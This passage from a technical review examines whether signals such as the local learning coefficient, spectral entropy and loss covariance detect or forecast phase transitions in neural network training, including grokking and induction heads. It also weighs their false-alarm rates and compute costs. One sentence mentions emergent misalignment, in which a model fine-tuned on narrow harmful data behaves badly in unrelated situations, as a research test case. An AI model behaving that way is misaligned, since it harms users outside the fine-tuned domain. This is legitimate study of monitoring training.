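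The author then varied the sparsity, the share of inputs in which a given feature is zero. At the usual sparsity of 0.7, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. At 0.3, it keeps exactly two features, one per dimension, so no superposition forms. The LLC drifted about three times as much at 0.3 as at 0.7, but it should have drifted less if its movement reflected the formation of superposition.

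The LLC also missed the emergence of features at around step 700, which had no measurable effect on it until the rank jump much later. The author concludes that the LLC is useful for confirming a transition alongside other measures, but not for detecting one alone.

These results depend on what counts as a transition. If effective rank follows the formula given earlier for effective dimension, a square with one corner missing has a value of 1.8 and a complete square has a value of 2, so the jump could be the arrival of a fourth feature. But every regular polygon has a value of 2, so the move from a square to a pentagon that Chen and colleagues observed would not appear as a rank jump. Some of the runs without a clean jump may still have moved from one solution to another.

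The comparison with random steps has a weakness too. If the LLC rises steadily throughout training and the rank jump comes 80% of the way through, the LLC at the jump will be higher than at 80% of random steps, even if the jump has no effect on it. It would be better to compare the LLC at the jump with its value at the same step in runs without a jump, or to compare its change at the jump with its other changes late in training.

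### Was anything reorganizing at low sparsity?

The runs at sparsity 0.3 lacked superposition, but each network still started from random weights and learned to represent two features in separate dimensions. Part of the drift may reflect that learning, so these runs control for superposition but not for reorganization in general.

Changing the sparsity also changes the pace of training. Each feature is active in 70% of inputs at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% at 0.7, so the network gets 2.3 times as many examples of it at 0.3 in the same number of steps. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that comparing networks after a fixed number of steps can be misleading. In a toy model with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, where every feature has room for its own dimension, 82% of features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 steps at a sparsity of 0.99, but none did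 after 8,000. The researchers caught the error because they had included a case where they knew superposition shouldn't occur. Their problem arose at much higher sparsities, so the effect between 0.3 and 0.7 is probably smaller, but it could still account for some of the difference in drift.

The LLC estimator could add to the difference. More frequent features increase the loss's curvature in the directions that affect them, which raises the estimate but not the true LLC. A direction that contributes 0.25 to the estimate at a sparsity of 0.7 would contribute 0.35 at a sparsity of 0.3 if its curvature were 2.3 times as high there, so the same change in the network would move the estimate more.

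### Drift is not a boundary

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries where the LLC curve levels off, whereas drift measures how far the curve moves. The threefold difference in drift, even if entirely real, therefore doesn't refute their rule. For example, a run in which the LLC climbs steadily from 0 to 9 has three times the drift of one in which it climbs from 0 to 1, pauses, and climbs to 3, but only the second run has an internal boundary. The forum test counts instead against the looser claim that any movement in the LLC means a circuit is forming.

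It also doesn't show that the boundary rule avoids false positives. The LLC curve usually levels off when a network finishes learning, so the rule could mark a boundary in a run with no transition between solutions. Testing this would require fixing the rule's smoothing and tolerance in advance, then applying the rule to the runs at sparsity 0.3 and the runs without a clean jump, and counting the boundaries.

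In three of the five runs of the small transformer language model, the rule put extra boundaries inside LM5. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from them because LLC estimates are noisy late in training. The extra boundaries may be false alarms, but the loss was still falling, so the network may have been learning something that nobody measured.

The one-layer language model is a more specific control because it can't form the two-layer induction circuit. Its LLC still fell between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues note that this resembles the fall in the two-layer model during LM3, just before the induction heads formed, and that each fall came before a bump in the loss. A fall like this is therefore not specific to induction circuits, but it may still mark some other change, because the one-layer model began to use token positions at around step 900.

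### Movement that comes from the sampler

The settings of the LLC estimator can also change the curve. Chen and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 throughout each training run because they couldn't predict which solutions the network would visit. This was too large near the most degenerate squares. The sampler escaped to a different solution, though the network had made no such transition, and the estimate became negative.

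To get usable estimates at known solutions, they reduced the step size by a factor of 20 to 2,000, depending on the solution, and lengthened each chain from 500 steps to 10,000. They also discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its steps below the loss at its starting point. The estimates then ranked the solutions largely as theory predicts, but the estimates for the second pentagon and the hexagon still differed by 0.9, even though their exact coefficients are equal.

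With a fixed step size, part of a jump in the LLC estimate can arise because the sampler stops escaping once the network reaches a less degenerate solution. The sign of the change would still be correct, but its size would be unreliable. A small movement along a plateau could also start or stop the escapes, producing a jump when no transition has occurred.

The 5% check is hard to use mid-training. Most of those checkpoints aren't minima, so a sampler that works properly will often find lower losses nearby. Researchers can instead repeat the estimates with a smaller step size or a different localization strength and see whether the boundary remains. Reusing the same random noise at every checkpoint, as Hoogland and colleagues do, smooths the curve, but noticeably only late in training. It doesn't remove an error caused by the step size, because every estimate uses the same step size.

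### A control for every signal

Researchers should test every signal of stage change in the same way. They would train many networks with different seeds, including some in a setting where the transition can't happen, and apply one detection rule to all of them. The false-alarm rate is how often the rule marks a stage change in the runs without a transition. Random steps from the same runs, matched for training progress, show how often a mark would fall near an event by chance.

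A network that starts at its best solution is an even stricter control, because it has no transition left to make. Neubauer and Assis reproduced the toy-model results, then tracked the loss and the LLC estimates across a wide range of sparsities, starting from both random and optimal weights. In runs that start at the optimum and stay there, any change in the LLC estimate comes from training noise or the sampler.

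Several experiments described earlier include parts of this test, though usually for another purpose.

| Signal | Case without the transition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | regression transformers that never turned from ridge regression to dMMSE | fell late in training anyway |
| LLC | image classifiers kept on SGD at a hundredfold learning rate | did not rise |
| Trajectory PCA | the same regression transformers | no turn from one solution to the other |
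| Trajectory PCA | random walks | regular turns without any stages |
| Hessian | networks with rescaled layers | sharpness changes, function does not |
| CKA | networks trained to manipulate the score | score falls, behaviour barely changes |
| Gradient statistics | arithmetic tasks that did not grok | batch-order sensitivity rose anyway |

The regression transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained are the best of these controls because they test two signals on the same real training runs. PCA distinguished the runs that changed from ridge regression to dMMSE, but the LLC fell late in training in every run. That fall may reflect the collapse of unused weights. If so, it is a false alarm only as a sign of the change to dMMSE. PCA also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted its axes to all the runs together.

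The Hessian and CKA have had less realistic tests. Both can change without a meaningful reorganization, as the cases in the table show, but those cases don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. None of the experiments on either signal measured a false-alarm rate over many seeds in a setting where a known transition was absent.

A handful of quiet runs wouldn't show that a signal rarely gives false alarms. If it gave none in 15 runs without a transition, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18% per run, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 such runs. Researchers can easily train that many toy models, but the LLC study of the two-layer language model had only five runs.

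## Does any signal arrive before the change, and at what cost?

A developer who wants to pause a run or change the training data before a behaviour appears needs a warning, meaning an alarm that is available before the event. Even a signal that never gives a false alarm may arrive too late for this. An alarm during or after the event is a confirmation, which can still help a developer choose which checkpoints to examine.

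Most published early warnings appear after the mechanism has started to form but before the behaviour changes, a gap also seen in the grokking run that Nanda and colleagues analysed. That is early enough for a developer who worries about the behaviour, but these warnings don't predict the mechanism.

### Critical slowing down

Climate scientists and ecologists have long looked for warnings of abrupt change. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) explains that similar statistical signatures should appear before many sudden shifts between equilibria, even in very different systems.

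The best known is critical slowing down. Suppose a system lies a small distance x from its equilibrium. At each step it recovers a fraction k of that distance, and random noise of variance σ² disturbs it again:

x_next = (1 − k)x + noise.

The variance of x then settles at σ² / (1 − (1 − k)²), and successive values have a correlation of 1 − k.

| Recovery per step, k | Steps to recover halfway | Variance of x | Correlation between successive steps |
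|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3σ² | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 5.3σ² | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50σ² | 0.99 |

Before some transitions, the basin that holds the system flattens gradually, so k shrinks towards zero. The system recovers more slowly from each disturbance, and its fluctuations grow. A researcher can measure both effects while the old equilibrium still exists.

A jump between two stable basins can happen without any such warning, because each basin can stay just as steep until the system crosses. The Bayesian transitions in singular learning theory are jumps of this kind, since the free energies of two solutions can cross without either solution becoming less stable. The theory behind the LLC therefore gives no reason to expect slowing before a transition. At best, a detector could catch such a jump in its first steps.

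Fluctuations during training can grow for other reasons. Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η has k = ηh. A higher learning rate makes each step noisier, and in shallow directions doubling it roughly doubles the variance of the parameters. A direction close to the edge of stability also fluctuates as much as a very flat one. At a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 10 gives 1 − k = 0.9 and a curvature of 190 gives −0.9, so both have a variance of 5.3σ². The correlation between parameter values at successive steps distinguishes them, because it is 0.9 in the flat direction and −0.9 in the steep one. But a researcher who recorded only every tenth step would find a correlation of 0.35 between successive recorded values in both directions.

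### Losses that fluctuate together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, look for warnings in the losses on individual examples. They reason that a new capability affects many examples at once, whereas memorizing an example affects only that one. When the optimizer starts to move along a direction that matters to a group of examples, their losses should rise and fall together. This should happen before the network has moved far enough for the capability to work, so the average loss may not have fallen yet.

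Their method uses a fixed set of examples, called the probe set. At regular intervals during training, they record the loss ℓᵢ on each example i. Over a sliding window of T recordings, they compute the covariance between every pair of examples,

C_ij = (1/T) Σₜ (ℓᵢ(t) − ℓ̄ᵢ)(ℓⱼ(t) − ℓ̄ⱼ),

where ℓ̄ᵢ is the average of ℓᵢ over the window. Each eigenvector of C describes a pattern in which the losses vary together, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly they do so. The researchers call the variance of the eigenvalues the spectral heat capacity and treat a spike in it as a warning. They also compute the participation ratio, which applies the formula for PCA effective dimension to these eigenvalues and roughly counts the patterns that are active at once.

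Suppose the window has four recordings and the probe set has three examples. If the three examples' losses differ from their averages by (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) across the recordings, they vary independently. The table compares this case with two coordinated patterns.

| Fluctuations | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three independent | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
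| all three rise and fall together | 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| the first rises when the second falls, the third stays constant | 2, 0, 0 | 0.89 | 1 |

In the last row the average loss never changes, so a loss curve would be flat while the spectral heat capacity rose.

A second version of the method randomly shifts the parameters around one checkpoint, instead of using the training path, and measures how the losses vary across the shifted copies. It suits the first few steps of training, when there is no window of past losses to use, but it needs a forward pass over the probe set for every copy.

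Hennick and Corlouer tested their signal on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads and emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful data starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They report early detection in all four settings with almost no tuning. The order in which the spectral heat capacity and the participation ratio change may also be informative. If the heat capacity spikes first, they infer that training is passing through a single narrow direction before others become active. If the participation ratio rises first, they infer that several directions are loosening together and that one later dominates.

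The deep linear networks show most clearly why the warning can come early. They first rotate their weights towards a useful direction and then amplify them along it. The losses fluctuate together during the rotation, before the amplification lowers them much. The signal therefore detects the start of a jump to a new direction, rather than the critical slowing down that occurs as an old basin gradually flattens.

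One method worked in very different settings, which is encouraging. But the researchers already knew how to reproduce and locate nearly all of these transitions, so the tests provide little evidence about false alarms.

A spike also doesn't always mean that more examples have begun to vary together. For n probe examples, the spectral heat capacity equals

(Σλₖ)² / n × (1/PR − 1/n),

where PR is the participation ratio. If a higher learning rate doubled the size of every fluctuation, each eigenvalue would quadruple and the spectral heat capacity would rise 16-fold, although the pattern was the same as before. The participation ratio would not change, so researchers should check it before interpreting a spike.

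A more basic objection is that gradual learning could also trigger the alarm. Suppose the losses on 100 probe examples each fall by 0.01 per recording, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05. Over a window of 20 recordings, the shared decline makes the largest eigenvalue about 134 times the others, even though no transition occurs. Subtracting a straight-line trend from each loss before computing the covariance would remove this effect, but it could also remove some of the evidence for a capability that develops smoothly. A developer may want to know about gradual learning too, but a signal that responds to all shared learning would be high for much of training and would not divide it into stages.

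The choice of probe examples matters even more. A random sample covers most of what a network can learn in a small arithmetic task, but a capability in a large language model may affect only one example in 10,000. A random probe set of 512 examples would then contain no affected examples 95% of the time. Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge this problem and argue that it applies to any interpretable detection method. They compare it to quantum chemistry, where calculations can miss a chemical bond breaking if the researcher describes the electrons with the wrong set of functions. A developer watching for a dangerous behaviour would therefore need examples on which that behaviour affects the loss, and these are difficult to find if nobody has seen the behaviour yet.

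### Grokking as a common test

Grokking is the best available test of early warning because networks generalize long after they fit the training data, held-out accuracy makes the onset of generalization easy to date, and researchers have tried many signals on it. Networks that fit their training data but never generalize provide natural controls.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied the LLC in networks that learn modular addition with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. They derived an exact formula for typical solutions. With K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, the LLC is

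λ = ½ min(K(d + p − 1), p · d(d + 1)/2).

The first expression is half the number of non-redundant weights. Each hidden unit has d incoming and p outgoing weights, but one combination is redundant, because doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged. For addition modulo 97, d is 194 and p is 97, so a network with 100 hidden units has an LLC of 14,500. If a solution uses only 60 distinct units, and certain regularity conditions hold, the LLC is 8,700. The researchers describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower LLC.

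They report that LLC curves estimated from the training data alone track the onset of generalization. This could help when held-out data are scarce, but it shows that the curves can confirm the change, not that they can warn of it. They also say that the LLC determines which solution is statistically preferable, while the optimizer's dynamics determine when the network moves. The estimate describes only the landscape around the current checkpoint, so a better solution could exist elsewhere for thousands of steps without affecting it.

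The most ambitious claim of early warning comes from Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They measure how evenly a network's activations spread over the available directions. Let λₖ be the variance along the k-th principal component of the activations just before the output layer, and pₖ its share of the total. With d dimensions, the normalized spectral entropy is

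H̃ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d.

The measure is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if one direction has all the variance. In a 128-dimensional layer, a value of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 directions with equal variance, and a value of 0.61 to about 19. It is closely related to PCA effective dimension, one of the best of the 53 measures in the comparison described earlier.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on a fifth of the possible additions modulo 97, with ten random seeds, and computed the entropy every 200 steps on 512 fixed training examples. The network fitted its training data within about 500 steps and reached 99% test accuracy at step 14,360 on average. Over that period the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.609. In five more runs, the entropy fell as the activations aligned with the periodic waves that the addition algorithm uses (the average correlation was −0.82).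 This is good evidence that, at least on this task, the entropy reflects how the network gradually builds the algorithm.

The evidence for a warning is less clear. According to the abstract, the entropy fell below a critical threshold of 0.609 in every run, on average 1,020 steps before generalization. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual seeds ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since the entropy was falling, a run that grokked at 0.654 did so before reaching the threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which raises an alarm when the entropy falls by more than 0.05 within five measurements. The lead is also counted up to the point where test accuracy reaches 99%, the end of its rise. If accuracy took at least that long to rise, a developer watching held-out accuracy would have had as much notice.

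On a second task, combining permutations of five objects, all ten networks grokked, at step 4,380 on average, but the same rule raised the alarm in time for only five. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the shorter runs, for which a 1,000-step detection window is too slow. The average entropy at grokking was also higher, at 0.655, so a threshold from one task would not transfer to another.

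They also use the entropy to forecast how many steps remain until grokking:

steps remaining = 245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65.

The formula predicts about 4,700 steps at an entropy of 0.70 and about 13,300 at the starting value of 0.78. Its errors have a standard deviation of roughly 3,000 steps. The grokking times themselves have a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps, judging by the confidence interval for their mean, so always guessing the average grokking step would do only somewhat worse than the formula. The researchers compare the formula with six other predictors, including the size of the weights, but not with this guess.

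Their headline error of 4.1% makes the advance forecasts look better than they are. They compare it with an error of 3.2% for runs left out of the fit, and that figure comes from forecasts made one step before grokking, when predicting that grokking was about to happen would be almost exactly right. The formula also needs constants from finished runs on the same task.

To test whether the entropy matters causally, the researchers replaced each example's activations with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% another example's. This delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. When they also made the size of the weights follow its normal course, the delay was 8,304 steps in the 28 of 30 runs that grokked. They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the growth of the weights, is the main driver of grokking.

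But the mixing doesn't directly keep the entropy high. If the examples in a batch are in random order, mixing two of them multiplies the whole covariance matrix by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which shrinks every direction in the same proportion and leaves the entropy unchanged. Mixing does contaminate the information the output layer gets about each example. That could slow learning for many reasons, and the slower learning could then make the entropy fall more slowly. The experiment shows that the delay isn't just an effect of weight size, but it doesn't show that entropy causes grokking. The researchers don't claim that the relationship is fully causal.

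The entropy can also fall without grokking. Truong and colleagues saw this in multilayer perceptrons, networks without attention, whose activations ended up almost unaligned with the waves that the transformers used. They conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary for grokking in their setting but not sufficient. The absence of a fall might therefore help rule out imminent grokking, but a fall alone would be an unreliable warning.

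Other signals have similar problems. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) proposes measuring attention heads during training, which takes little compute. The average similarity between heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 near grokking, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held steady. The rise might serve as a warning if it reliably came before grokking, but the larger change, the fall, comes too late. How far the heads diverge also depends on their size. In very small heads, the divergence was of the same order of magnitude as in control networks trained on random labels, where there is no rule to discover, although the two groups were still statistically distinguishable.

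*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) tracks synergy, the information that units provide jointly but not separately. With low weight decay, synergy rose rapidly early in training, but the network didn't generalize yet. Synergy then dropped, later rose again, and fell a second time, and test accuracy improved during this second fall. An alarm triggered by the first rise would have come long before grokking, but the drop that followed could easily have persuaded a developer that the alarm was false.

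In *The Spectral Edge Thesis*, Xu (2026) instead looks for gaps between the singular values of recent parameter updates, again over a rolling window, and reports that 19 of 20 quantitative predictions held. That result supports the framework as a description of training, but it doesn't show how often the signal gives false alarms. The sensitivity to batch order described earlier rose clearly before grokking, but it also rose on tasks where grokking never happened.

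*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (October 2026) suggests why such failures are common. It attributes grokking to poor alignment between the parameter region that fits the training data and the one that fits the validation data, which leaves a large region that fits only the training data. Depending on the learning rate and weight decay, a network may stay there and memorize, or eventually leave and grok. Two runs with the same data, architecture and loss landscape could therefore have different outcomes. The study also uses counterexamples that don't grok to argue that several common indicators are insufficient.

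The study's own test of alignment doesn't predict when a run will change either. The study trains networks over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, counts how many memorize, grok, generalize promptly or fail to learn, and repeats the grid with different amounts of training data to see how the outcomes change. This describes a family of runs rather than the timing of a change in any one of them, and the study calls the geometric reasoning behind the test a heuristic.

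### The cost of each measurement

Estimating the local learning coefficient takes much more compute than most of the other signals. Hoogland and colleagues used 20 sampling chains of 200 steps for each estimate, or 4,000 gradients per checkpoint. The estimates for the training run of their three-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on A100 GPUs. Using fewer chains reduced the time for a run's estimates to about 2 TPU hours, although TPU and A100 hours aren't directly comparable.

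If the sampler's batches are the same size as the training batches, one such estimate takes 8% as much computation as the 50,000-step training run. Estimates at 13 checkpoints would take more computation than the training run. Each estimate's share would be smaller in a longer run, provided that larger models don't need longer chains.

The next table gives compute in multiples of one gradient calculation on one batch. The estimates assume that a Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as a gradient, and a forward pass about a third as much.

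| Signal | Work at one checkpoint | Approximate cost in batch gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | 20 chains of 200 steps | 4,000 |
| Full Hessian, three-million-parameter model | one Hessian-vector product per parameter | 3.4 million |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 20 rounds of power iteration | 20 |
| Critical sharpness | five or six evaluations of the loss | 2 |
| Gradient conflict between individual tokens | a separate gradient for every token | 1,000 |
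| Sensitivity to batch order | nine repeats of four gradients | 36 |
| Gradient norm | recorded during training, or recomputed | 0 or 1 |
| CKA, output PCA, spectral entropy, loss covariance | forward passes on fixed inputs | ⅓ per batch of inputs |

Even the signals that usually take little compute can take a lot if they need many inputs or frequent measurements. A CKA score on 10,000 inputs, in batches of 100, would take about as much compute as 33 gradients. Recording the losses on one batch of probe examples adds about 3% to training compute if done every ten steps and 33% if done at every step. Truong and colleagues put the overhead of their entropy measurement below 1%, which is plausible because they measure once every 200 steps.

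One argument for the LLC is that estimating it scales better than computing the full Hessian. For the three-million-parameter model, the full Hessian would take about 840 times as much computation as an LLC estimate. But researchers who use curvature to find stages rarely need the full matrix. In the table, the largest eigenvalue takes about 1/200 as much computation as the LLC, and the computation for both grows in proportion to that for a gradient. Even the 175 rounds of power iteration in the earlier example with close eigenvalues would take far less computation than 4,000 sampler steps.

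The LLC has a practical advantage in large language models. Its sampler needs only ordinary gradients, so it can run with fast attention code, which often doesn't support Hessian-vector products. Critical sharpness also avoids Hessian-vector products and takes much less compute. A better reason to use the LLC is that it can detect changes in degeneracy that the top Hessian eigenvalues miss.

A signal that changes before an event can still give a late warning if it takes too long to compute. If the sampler and the training run use the same hardware and batch size, 4,000 sampler steps take as long as 4,000 training steps. A change in the LLC that began 1,000 steps before an event would then produce an alarm about 3,000 steps after the event. Running all 20 chains in parallel would cut the computation time to about 200 steps but require 20 times the hardware. A developer could also pause training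 during each estimate. The slope rule adds a delay that faster hardware can't remove, because it needs later checkpoints to establish that the curve has levelled off.
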